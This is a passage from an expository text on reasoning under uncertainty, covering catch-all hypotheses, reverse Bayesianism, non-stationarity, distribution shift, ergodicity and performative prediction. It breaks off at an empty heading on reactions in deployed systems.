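The likelihood, P(E given H), is how strongly one should expect the evidence if H is true. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of prior probability times likelihood over all the hypotheses, including the catch-all.

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish traveller and gives malaria a probability of 50%, typhoid 30% and "something else" 20%. A blood test then produces a result that occurs in 10% of malaria cases and 5% of typhoid cases. She doesn't know how often it occurs in the remaining cases, because she doesn't know which diseases they include. The probability of "something else" falls to 3% if she assumes the result occurs in 1% of those cases, and rises to 61% if she assumes 50%. Across all possible assumptions, it ranges from 0 to 75%.

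She can still use the test to compare the diseases she can name. Malaria was 5/3 times as probable as typhoid before the test and is 10/3 times as probable after it, whatever she assumes about the catch-all. If she only has to decide which of the two drugs to give, that ratio may be enough. If she also has to decide whether to isolate the patient in case the disease is new, she needs the probability that it is new, which she can't get from the test.

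Philosophers have tried to give the catch-all more structure. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe Patrick Maher's proposal to include a placeholder with a probability above zero for each theory that scientists have yet to formulate. But unless somebody can say what the missing theory would predict, a placeholder has the same defect as "something else".

The economists Karni and Vierø (2014) modelled decision-makers who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. They showed how, under certain assumptions, a person's choices reveal the probability she assigns to making such a discovery and the utility she assigns to the unimaginable consequence. A planner could therefore fill in the "something else" column of her decision table. But the figures would reflect how hopeful or fearful she is about the unknown, and she could not check them against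 the unknown itself.

### When a new possibility turns up

Economists use the term unawareness for the state of a person who has never conceived of a possibility, as distinct from one who has considered it and thinks it unlikely. Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot make an unaware person aware, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already under consideration. A hypothesis with a prior of zero also stays at zero, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

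Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of what should happen when the list grows. In their account, a person starts with the acts and consequences she knows about, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four conceivable states. People can then make three kinds of discovery:

- A new consequence. Columbus could have foreseen sinking or turning back, but not reaching a continent that he did not know existed. A third consequence raises the number of conceivable states from four to nine.
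- A new act. Physicists knew about explosions and electricity long before Enrico Fermi found that a nuclear chain reaction could produce them. A third act splits each of the four states in two, which makes eight.
- A new link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not realise that the bowls were breeding the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

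Karni and Vierø's assumptions imply that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If A and B were incompatible possibilities with probabilities above zero, then

P(A) / P(B) before the discovery = P(A) / P(B) after it

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, she adds new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion.

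Suppose the owner of the sandwich shop realises that a coach party might raise demand to 40. If she gives this a probability of 0.1, under reverse Bayesianism she multiplies her old probabilities for demand of 10 to 13 (0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) by 0.9, which gives 0.18, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.18 and keeps the ratios between them the same.

The rule gives her no basis for choosing 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.3. A rough estimate is enough here, because ordering 12 sandwiches remains best as long as the coach has no more than a one-in-four chance of coming. She would need a better estimate if missing the coach party could put her out of business. The rule also applies only after she has thought of coaches, so it could not have helped with her earlier orders. Karni and Vierø claim only that it makes behaviour after a surprise predictable "at least partially".

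Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the old ratios should always stay the same when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, because the party would explain the visit without an affair. In another example, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed physicists' confidence in older rival claims about the speed of light.

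A defender of the rule could divide the man's change of mind into two stages. He first becomes aware of the surprise party and keeps the old ratio, and then he learns something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second stage is artificial because he learns nothing more after hearing the suggestion. They accept that the rule may be reasonable in more limited settings, such as when the new possibility excludes all the old ones and is irrelevant to their relative probabilities.

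The shop owner's case would be less simple if thinking of coaches reminded her that a new coach station was opening nearby. Its staff would need lunch too, so demand of 13 would become more likely relative to demand of 10. She has to judge from her knowledge of the shop what the new possibility implies about the old ones, and so whether to keep the old ratios between their probabilities.

### A coin that changes

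A statistician can also fail to notice that her list of hypotheses omits the true process, even as data accumulate. Suppose she considers only coins whose probability of heads never changes, and starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The coin she observes lands heads 90% of the time for 500 tosses and 10% of the time for the next 500. Her model is misspecified, meaning that none of her hypotheses describes the true process.

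After h heads in n tosses, she estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows how this estimate changes during the experiment, along with the standard deviation of her belief, which measures how unsure she is.

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Her estimate | Standard deviation | True probability on the latest toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 460 | 0.77 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
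| 750 | 475 | 0.63 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.1 |

By the end, she is about 95% sure that the probability of heads lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The true probability for the next toss is 0.1, about 25 standard deviations below her estimate. She would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, but the ticket is worth only 10 cents, so she would lose an average of 35 cents per toss. Her credences still obey every rule of probability, so nobody could construct a Dutch book against her.

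Her standard deviation stays small because, under her hypotheses, the order of the tosses carries no information. A fair coin that gave 500 heads in a random order would have left her with the same beliefs. Under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false becomes more and more confident in the one that fits the data best, which here is a coin with a fixed 0.5 probability of heads.

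Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes the strong claim that what an analyst leaves out of a model does not show up at all, even as wider error bars. That is true of the statistician's standard deviation, but her data contain a clear warning. If the probability of heads had been constant, the chance of 500 heads splitting 450 to 50 between the two halves would be less than one in 10^160. She would have seen that something was wrong if she had compared the halves. In Fauriat's own example, a turkey is fed every morning by a farmer who is fattening it for a holiday, and its records contain no unusual pattern that could warn it before that day.

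### Enlarging the model

The Bayesian replies that the statistician should have used more hypotheses. Suppose she had allowed the coin to change once, at any toss, to any other probability of heads. Even if she had given such a change a prior probability of one in a million, she would have been virtually certain of it after the 1,000 tosses. She would have placed the change close to toss 500 and estimated the current probability of heads at about 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. On this view, her mistake was to give a change a probability of zero, which the rules of probability did not require.

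The reply works well for this coin, but "the coin changes once" is only one way to enlarge the model. The coin might instead change often, gradually, or only when someone places a large bet, and each alternative needs its own prior and likelihood. Bayesians often average their predictions over many models, but the average covers only the models they have included.

Flexibility also reduces the amount of useful data, because old tosses are less informative about the next one if the coin might change at any moment. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin that never changes, the original statistician knows the probability of heads to within a standard deviation of 0.016. A more cautious colleague who trusts only the last 50 tosses has a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than four times as large. If the coin really is constant, she has given up precision without any benefit.

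In theory, a reasoner could include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Soares noted that such a reasoner, if unbounded and in a computable universe, would never overlook a likely hypothesis. This method, Solomonoff induction, gives more weight to shorter programs, but mathematicians have proved that no computer can carry it out exactly. Any real Bayesian therefore has to decide which hypotheses to leave out. She can revise that decision when her predictions fail, but Bayes' rule gives her no method for noticing the failure or thinking of better hypotheses.

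### Better probabilities and precaution

It can still be useful to improve the probabilities that people do have. The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs a research programme on "superforecasters", people who forecast political and economic events with unusual accuracy. In 2022, the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors called the programme a masquerade, arguing that forecasting tournaments of this kind give no guide to rare disasters. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replied that society can have both better forecasts and more awareness of systemic risks, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers.

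They compare the problem to setting an alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more real threats but also goes off more often when there is none. In their illustration, an alarm based on ordinary forecasts that catches half of the real threats also goes off in 31% of harmless cases. With superforecasters, the figure is 16%. If the alarm is set to catch 84% of the threats, the false alarm rates rise to 67% and 50%, respectively. Better forecasting improves the trade-off, but people who fear disaster can still argue for a more sensitive setting.

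Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can choose a setting without some judgment of probability. Anyone can tell a story in which a new technology destroys the world, as people have done with genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Governments can't afford to prepare for every such story, so they have to decide which are plausible enough to act on. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. He would not have needed an exact figure to see a reason to buy more masks.

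They also concede a good deal to Taleb. The programme's successes came on questions that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely, with answers due soon. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody knows how quickly. Their argument is also limited to threats that somebody has already described. A government can ask forecasters about a pandemic, but it cannot ask them about a danger that nobody has thought of. It has to prepare for such dangers with precautions that would help in many kinds of emergency, such as spare hospital beds and food reserves.

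## What it means for a process to be non-stationary

The statistician went wrong by assuming that the coin's probability of heads was constant, when it fell from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through the tosses. Most people would call that coin non-stationary without needing a definition. Other cases are harder to classify, because a process can look erratic while its probabilities stay fixed, or look steady just before they change.

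Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, give the standard definition from probability theory. Write X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on for the observations. The process is strictly stationary if, for every length t and every delay m,

(X(1), …, X(t)) and (X(1 + m), …, X(t + m)) have the same joint distribution.

If a process is stationary, someone who starts watching on day 1 and someone who starts on day 1,001 face the same probabilities for everything they might see, including patterns across several days. A machine might print H or T with equal chance, independently each time, for a year and then start repeating the previous letter nine times in ten. Any single letter is still equally likely to be H or T, but long runs become far more common, so the process is not stationary.

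Four simple processes show how the definition works. The first is repeated rolls of a die. The second is a random walk, such as a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one with equal chance at each step. Its position has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps. The other two are the daily sales of two sandwich shops. One shop sells an average of 20 sandwiches on Fridays and 12 on other days, and the other sells 12 a day until a nearby office closes and 7 a day afterwards.

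| Process | What depends on the date | What a forecaster can use |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated die | Nothing | The whole record |
| Random walk | How far the counter may have strayed from zero | The latest position and the rule for each step |
| Shop with busy Fridays | Average demand, by day of the week | Past sales on the same weekday |
| Shop that loses an office | Average demand, before and after the closure | Sales since the closure, if she has noticed it |

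Only the die is stationary, but the walk and the busy Fridays cause a forecaster little trouble. The steps of the walk are stationary even though its positions are not, which is why statisticians often study the changes in a series instead of its levels. The weekly pattern repeats, so the owner can learn it. But the earlier sales give no indication of when the closure will come or how large it will be.

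### Why "the distribution changes" is not a definition

Researchers often study trial-and-error learning using bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms and sees only the reward from that arm. Many papers call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that, by this definition, the same bandit can be both stationary and non-stationary.

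Their example has two arms. Arm 1 pays $1 with probability 0.8 in every round. For arm 2, the machine picks a new probability before every round, either 0 or 1 with equal chance. Arm 2 can be described as having a probability that changes, on average, every other round. But each pick is independent of the earlier ones and the learner cannot see it in advance, so to her arm 2 looks exactly like an arm with a fixed probability of 0.5. However long she played, the rewards would never be evidence for one description over the other.

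The same trick works on any bandit, because one can declare that whichever reward came up in a round had a probability of 1. A fair coin's probability of heads then keeps jumping between 0 and 1, and a strict determinist might well describe the coin that way.

How a learner describes the process can reduce what she earns. Thompson sampling is a popular method in which the learner draws a random guess for each arm from her current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest guess. If she believes that arm 2 has a fixed probability of 0.5, she always plays arm 1 and earns 80 cents a round. If she tries to track arm 2's current probability, her guess for it is 1 in half the rounds, and she plays arm 2 in those rounds, so her average falls to 65 cents. Liu and colleagues found this excessive exploration in several versions of Thompson sampling designed for changing environments. The description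 also affects how researchers score learners, because a common measure called dynamic regret compares them with someone who knows each new probability.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose a definition that refers only to rewards. A bandit is stationary if, for every sequence of arms, the rewards have the same joint distribution no matter which rounds the sequence is played in. For example, playing arm 2, arm 1, arm 2 in rounds 1, 2 and 3 must give the same joint distribution of rewards as playing them in rounds 7, 12 and 50. Their two-armed example is stationary under this definition, because the probabilities of the rewards depend on which arms the player chooses and not on when she plays them.

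### Regimes that switch

Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of picking a new probability for arm 2 before each round. Arm 2 will then alternate between stretches where it pays every time and stretches where it pays nothing, each lasting 200 rounds on average. Rewards from arm 2 in neighbouring rounds agree with probability 0.995, while rewards 100 rounds apart agree with probability 0.68. This bandit is non-stationary under Liu and colleagues' definition because it matters which rounds the learner plays.

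In probability theory, the same arm is strictly stationary. Judged before play begins, its chance of paying is 50% in every round, and the probability that two consecutive rewards match is 0.995, whether they come in rounds 1 and 2 or in rounds 1,001 and 1,002. The joint probabilities depend on the gap between rounds, not on when the rounds occur.

Min and Russo warn that "nonstationary" has different meanings in bandit research and probability theory. In bandit research, it means that the hidden state of the environment may change from one round to another. In probability theory, it means that some differences can be predicted from the time alone, such as lower rewards at night than during the day. They suggest that it is often clearer to treat these predictable differences as context, in this case by giving the learner the time of day as an input.

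Economists call a process like the slow version of arm 2 "regime-switching". The current probability of a reward keeps switching between 0 and 1, but the rule for those switches never changes, so the process is stationary at a higher level. How useful this is to a forecaster depends on how much data she has. A record of 100,000 rounds would contain about 500 switches, enough to estimate how often they happen. A record of 300 rounds might contain only one, which she could not tell from a permanent break.

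The statistician's 1,000 tosses fit a coin whose probability of heads changed once and for good, but they also fit a coin whose probability switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every few hundred tosses. Under both accounts, the probability of heads on the next toss is close to 0.1. For a toss 10,000 tosses later, it is still 0.1 under the first account but about 0.5 under the second.

### Distribution shift

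Engineers more often speak of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. They usually describe it in terms of inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, and labels, such as the correct diagnosis.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict heart disease, and the model is wrong about 5% of patients over sixty and 20% of younger ones. Its error rate is 6.5% at a hospital where 90% of patients are over sixty and 18.5% at a student clinic where 90% are younger, even though a patient of a given age and condition has the same risk in both places.

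In label shift, the labels become more or less common, but the cases with a given label look the same as before. Suppose that all year, 80% of clinic patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of those without flu. In winter, when half the patients have flu, a patient with a fever has an 80% chance of having flu. In summer, when 5% have flu, the chance is 17%. A model trained in winter will diagnose flu far too often in summer.

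In concept shift, the probability of an outcome changes for the same input. A bank's model may have learned that 5% of households with a certain income and debt fail to repay their loans. If interest rates rise, 9% of such households may fail to repay, even though their applications look the same as before.

Distribution shift can occur without non-stationarity. Halley's Breslau figures could have been wrong for England even if death rates in both places had stayed constant for centuries. Shift can also occur within a stationary process, if engineers train a system during one long regime and use it in the next. A non-stationary process need not cause a harmful shift. A model trained on a year of sales, with the day of the week as an input, can account for higher sales on Fridays.

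### A gamble with a good average and bad prospects

People also confuse non-stationarity with non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averages over one long history converge to averages over all the histories that could have happened. Rolls of a fair die are ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times and a million people who roll it once each will both get an average close to 3.5.

A gambler repeatedly stakes all her wealth on a coin toss. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run with about as many heads as tails, her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) describes a gamble with these two growth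 rates.

If she starts with $100, two rounds leave her with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The mean is $110.25, yet she loses money in three cases out of four. After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents, and she has only a 14% chance of being ahead. About two-thirds of that mean comes from sequences with at least 70 heads, which happen about once in 25,000 attempts.

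The gambler knows every probability, and the multipliers are stationary, like the rolls of a die, but her wealth is non-ergodic. If she staked a fixed $100 each time, to win $50 or lose $40, her gains and losses would add instead of multiply, and over many rounds she would average close to $5 a round, provided she could cover her losses along the way. Even in the original gamble, changes in the logarithm of her wealth behave ergodically. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that their average converges to the expected value, which here is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.05 a round.

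Whether to accept the gamble therefore depends on the person's objective. Someone who maximises expected dollars will accept every time, but someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth will decline. So will someone who maximises long-run growth, because the two rules are the same when wealth multiplies. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) matches other utility functions to other ways wealth can grow. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people took fewer risks when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it. Their choices came close to those that maximise growth.

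A process can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with probabilities of heads of 0.9 and 0.1, and then tosses that coin repeatedly. The joint distribution of the tosses doesn't change over time, but in the long run any one history averages 90% or 10% heads, while the average over all histories is 50%. Conversely, a die that is loaded for its first hundred rolls and fair afterwards is non-stationary, but its long-run average still converges to 3.5. Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, notes that economists had largely overlooked processes that are ergodic but non-stationary. Some mathematicians define ergodicity only for stationary processes, which rules out such cases, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

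### Change with a known law

Non-stationarity and radical uncertainty are independent. Iodine-131, which doctors use to treat thyroid disease, loses half its radioactivity about every eight days. A sample that produces 1,000 decays a minute today will produce about 500 a minute in eight days. The process is non-stationary because the expected count depends on the date, but physicists know how it changes, so a hospital can treat the doses as a matter of risk rather than radical uncertainty.

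A process can be stationary even when its probabilities are unknown. If a player draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, puts it back and shakes the urn each time, the draws are independent and identically distributed, and therefore stationary, but she still does not know the probability of drawing black. If strangers might have added other objects before the first draw, she cannot even list what she might draw, although the contents never change after that.

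| | Law known | Law unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | A fair die | An urn with unknown contents |
| Non-stationary | Radioactive decay | Demand for a product that a future invention may replace |

In practice the two conditions often occur together, because stationarity lets people learn probabilities from records. Repeated draws would not reveal the urn's contents if somebody kept changing them. Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, counts a lack of stationarity among the three usual sources of radical uncertainty, along with vague questions and incomplete lists of outcomes. Radioactive decay shows that his claim needs a condition, because change prevents calculation only if people can neither derive the law it follows nor learn that law from the data they have.

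### Davidson's argument

Paul Davidson, an economist who co-founded the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics*, argued that much of economic life fails that condition. In *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?*, Davidson (2012) begins by observing that a reliable forecast should rest on a sample from the future, which nobody can collect. He says mainstream economists get round this by assuming that the economy is ergodic, meaning that averages over past records match averages over all the histories that might unfold. Under that assumption, the future is the "statistical shadow" of the past.

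Davidson thought this assumption was false for many important decisions. He cited Keynes's 1939 complaint that the economic environment is not homogeneous over time, which he took to mean that economic data are not stationary. He also held that a process must be stationary to be ergodic, so he concluded that past data cannot supply probabilities for, say, the returns on a factory over thirty years. People who realise this keep some of their income as money to leave their options open. Firms then sell less, and unemployment can persist.

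*A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics* argues that people create the economic future by what they do, whereas nothing that Congress or the United Nations does will alter the date of an eclipse. It puts Taleb's rare disasters in the same category as eclipses because, on its interpretation, Taleb gives them a fixed but tiny probability. Hail states the contrast most sharply in *Uncertainty is central to Keynesian economics*. In an ergodic system, the probabilities exist even if finding them would be too expensive or difficult for anyone, while in a non-ergodic system they "do not and cannot exist".

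If "non-ergodic" has its mathematical meaning, Davidson's conclusion does not follow. The gambler's wealth is non-ergodic, yet she can calculate its whole distribution for any future round. Someone tossing one of the two coins can tell after a few dozen tosses which one she has, and from then on her forecasts are as good as anyone's could be. Davidson needed the stronger claim that no fixed probability law governs the economy. Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, suggest saying so directly, by distinguishing randomness that follows a probability law from randomness that does not. This keeps the substance of his view and avoids the mathematical difficulty. They also object to his calling ergodic outcomes "predetermined", which is an odd word for the result of a random process.

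No one has yet shown that there is no law rather than an undiscovered one. O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, argued that people could never find out whether they live in an ergodic world, because ergodicity concerns what happens over infinite time. He preferred to explain uncertainty by the limits of human knowledge. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes Davidson's reply that astronomers never reach infinity either, yet predict eclipses to the minute.

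Astronomers have strong evidence for a stable law of planetary motion, even though their record is finite, because they have a theory of why planets move as they do and a long list of successful predictions. Evidence that no law exists is much harder to get. When a forecast fails, economists learn that the model behind it was wrong, but some model they have not tried might have succeeded. A statistician who had tried only models in which a coin's bias stays constant could have decided that her coin obeyed no law, when "0.9 for 500 tosses, then 0.1" described it perfectly well.

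Davidson's argument about choices is his better one, because it gives a reason why economic laws might not last instead of relying on failed forecasts. But it doesn't rule out that people's choices follow some pattern of their own. He also complained that O'Donnell's view would undermine the case for government policy, since officials who cannot know how the economy works have no reason to expect their measures to improve it. But officials in a non-ergodic economy could not calculate the effects of their measures either.

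A manufacturer who has to decide this year has no well-founded probability to use, whether the relevant law is undiscovered or does not exist. The difference matters more to researchers. Astronomers could not predict when a comet would return until Halley recognised three past comets as the same one and predicted its return for about 1758. He could do this from old records because the comet had been following a law all along. If Davidson is right about investment, there is no such law to find, however long people collect economic data.

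## Processes that react to the decisions made about them

People can read a forecast and change their plans, whereas Halley's prediction had no effect on his comet's path. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he believed that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the result. If he was right, a correct model can become inaccurate when people act on its forecasts.

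### Policies that change behaviour

The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about policy in 1976. Economists used to estimate from past records how households and firms behave, then use those estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. But the households and firms in the records were responding to the old policy. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a historical relation between inflation and unemployment which seemed to show that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once a government tries this, workers expect higher inflation and ask for higher wages, so unemployment need not fall.

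Under this argument, known as the Lucas critique, a model may forecast well while policy stays the same and still be useless for choosing a new one. According to *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's tastes, technology and resources, which he expected to stay the same when policy changed. As the title suggests, not everyone accepts that these models avoid the problem.

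Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. In 1971 the authorities removed direct controls on bank lending, and a statistical relation they had used to manage the money supply broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked that such regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because the number of books in a home predicts success at school. If many families do this, the number of books will predict success less well.

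Kay and King use "reflexivity" to describe how beliefs about a social system change the way it behaves. According to Athenarium's summary of their book, Goodhart's law best expresses this idea. Kay and King also doubt that Lucas solved the problem he identified. *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty* (Project Syndicate, 2023) quotes a passage criticising the models Lucas praised because they "assumed a stable and unchanging structure of the economy" and could not cope with the 2008 financial crisis.

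A prediction can defeat itself even when nobody is gaming a measure. When a concert ends, a navigation app may direct thousands of drivers to the same quiet road and make it slow, though they are only trying to get home.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern with a theorem. Suppose publishing a forecast p leads to an outcome R(p), and both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then at least one forecast satisfies p = R(p) and so comes true after everybody has reacted to it.

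The theorem proves that such a forecast exists but does not give a way to find it. Suppose a ministry forecasts how much the price of onions will rise by next season, in per cent. If it forecasts no change, the average rise is 10%. In general,

average rise = 10 + e × forecast

The number e measures how strongly people react. It might be 0.5 if shoppers and traders stock up when they expect higher prices, or −1.2 if farmers plant more onions instead. The ministry's first forecast is zero, and each later forecast is the average it observed the time before.

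| Season | Forecast (e = 0.5) | Average rise | Forecast (e = −1.2) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | −2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 12.4 | −4.88 |

A forecast comes true on average if it equals 10/(1 − e), which is 20 when shoppers stock up and about 4.5 when farmers plant more. Each update multiplies the forecast's distance from that value by the size of e. In the shoppers' case, the distance falls from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5. In the farmers' case, it grows from 4.5 to 5.5, 6.5 and 7.9, with the forecasts landing alternately above and below the value that would have been right on average.

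A more cautious ministry could set each new forecast halfway between its last forecast and the last outcome. With e = −1.2, its forecasts would be 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.55, so they would soon settle. Halfway steps would not help if people stocked up so eagerly that e was above 1, because each step would move the forecast further away in the same direction.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended this reasoning to machine learning. They called a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. They replaced the single fixed data distribution of ordinary learning theory with a separate one for each model, D(θ), which is the distribution of the data that appear after engineers deploy a model with parameters θ.

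A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk on the data it produced, so engineers who retrain on those data get the same model. They can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts it.

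Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant β measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the onion forecasts, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β both equal 1 and ε equals |e|. The theorem therefore covers e = 0.5 but not e = −1.2.

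The guarantee fails if any one of these assumptions does not hold. This seriously limits its use for neural networks, whose loss usually lacks the required curvature in their parameters. Later theorems relax this condition by measuring how the data change with a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

The stable and optimal onion forecasts are the same because the forecast shifts the average price without affecting the spread around it. The 2020 paper uses an example about biased coins to show how stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Two types of coin are equally common. With illustrative numbers, type A lands heads 56% of the time and type B 44% when the model predicts 50% for both. Each percentage point that the model's prediction moves away from 50% shifts the true probability by 0.4 points in the same direction.

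| Model | Prediction for type A | True probability for type A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Optimal | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |

The figures for type B mirror those for type A. The stable model's predictions match what happens. The optimal model exaggerates by 12 points but has a lower error, because its exaggeration makes the coins more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error this way "steering", in contrast to learning. A company can improve its predictions by steering its customers, without understanding them any better.

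Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the strongest answer to Morgenstern and also a reason not to be satisfied with it. He proves that a forecaster can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on any chosen list of statistical checks, however the outcomes react to the predictions. This holds even when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, because the forecaster may randomise. Suppose an event happens only when the published probability is below 50%. Any fixed forecast will be wrong, but a forecaster who announces 49% and 51% equally often will see the event half the time, which matches her average forecast. Her forecasts would still fail a check that looked at the two announcements separately. The result covers predictions that change outcomes, but not people who change the information that the model uses.

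Perdomo also shows that predictions can pass every check and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose depositors' panic makes a bank's chance of failing always equal the chance that a rating agency publishes. If the agency announces 50% for every bank, half of them fail and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish between banks. If it announces 0%, no bank fails, and if it announces 100%, every bank fails. Its error is zero in both cases, so to prefer one to the other, the agency needs an objective that counts the failures themselves.

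### People who adapt on purpose

Some people react to a model because they want a particular decision from it. In the usual formal treatment, called strategic classification, a person changes her recorded features if she gains more from the better decision than she loses by making the change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia in which local officials learned the formula used to decide who qualified for a welfare programme, and manipulation then reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

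Fraud and spam are harder because the opponent keeps looking for whatever the current filter misses. Suppose a bank blocks unusual payments above $500, and thieves respond by taking $499 at a time. Engineers who retrain the filter on the latest records will find hardly any fraud above $500. If they conclude that large payments are safe and drop the rule, the thieves will go back to large payments. Large frauds were rare in the records because of the rule, much as a forecast of a high onion price may lead to a low one.

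Companies often keep their rules secret and retrain their models regularly. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that retraining can converge slowly or never. They proposed estimating beforehand how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour, and relying less on behaviour that is easy to change.

In an experiment in Kenya, researchers used a smartphone app to record how 1,557 people used their phones. They first paid participants to change particular habits, and found that people alter outgoing communications more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants were told how the app classified them, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that allowed for people changing their behaviour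 to influence the result.

The experiment is good evidence that planning for gaming can work, in a setting where researchers could measure the costs and participants had little time to invent new tricks. Theoretical models of gaming are more fragile. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if everyone games a classifier rationally, retraining can reach a stable point under natural conditions, but that this point disappears if some people do not game it at all. Learning theorists also study a worst case in which an adversary chooses every outcome, and judge the learner by its regret.

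### Systems that react to one another

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on genetics. He found that one seller repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and ten rounds raised them almost elevenfold. The higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

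Either formula would have produced a stable price if the competitor's price had been fixed. The prices kept growing because the product of the two multipliers was above 1, just as the onion forecasts diverged when the size of e was above 1. These formulas were simple rules, not learned models, but retraining may also fail to settle down when several companies train models on data that all of them influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe theorems that give conditions under which it does settle down. One of these conditions depends on the average sensitivity across the participants, so a company cannot tell whether it holds by testing only its own model.

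Competition can also weaken a reaction. A navigation app used by every driver in a city will shift traffic with each recommendation, but one used by 1% of drivers will barely affect it. Morgenstern had already noted that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts.

### Reactions in deployed systems

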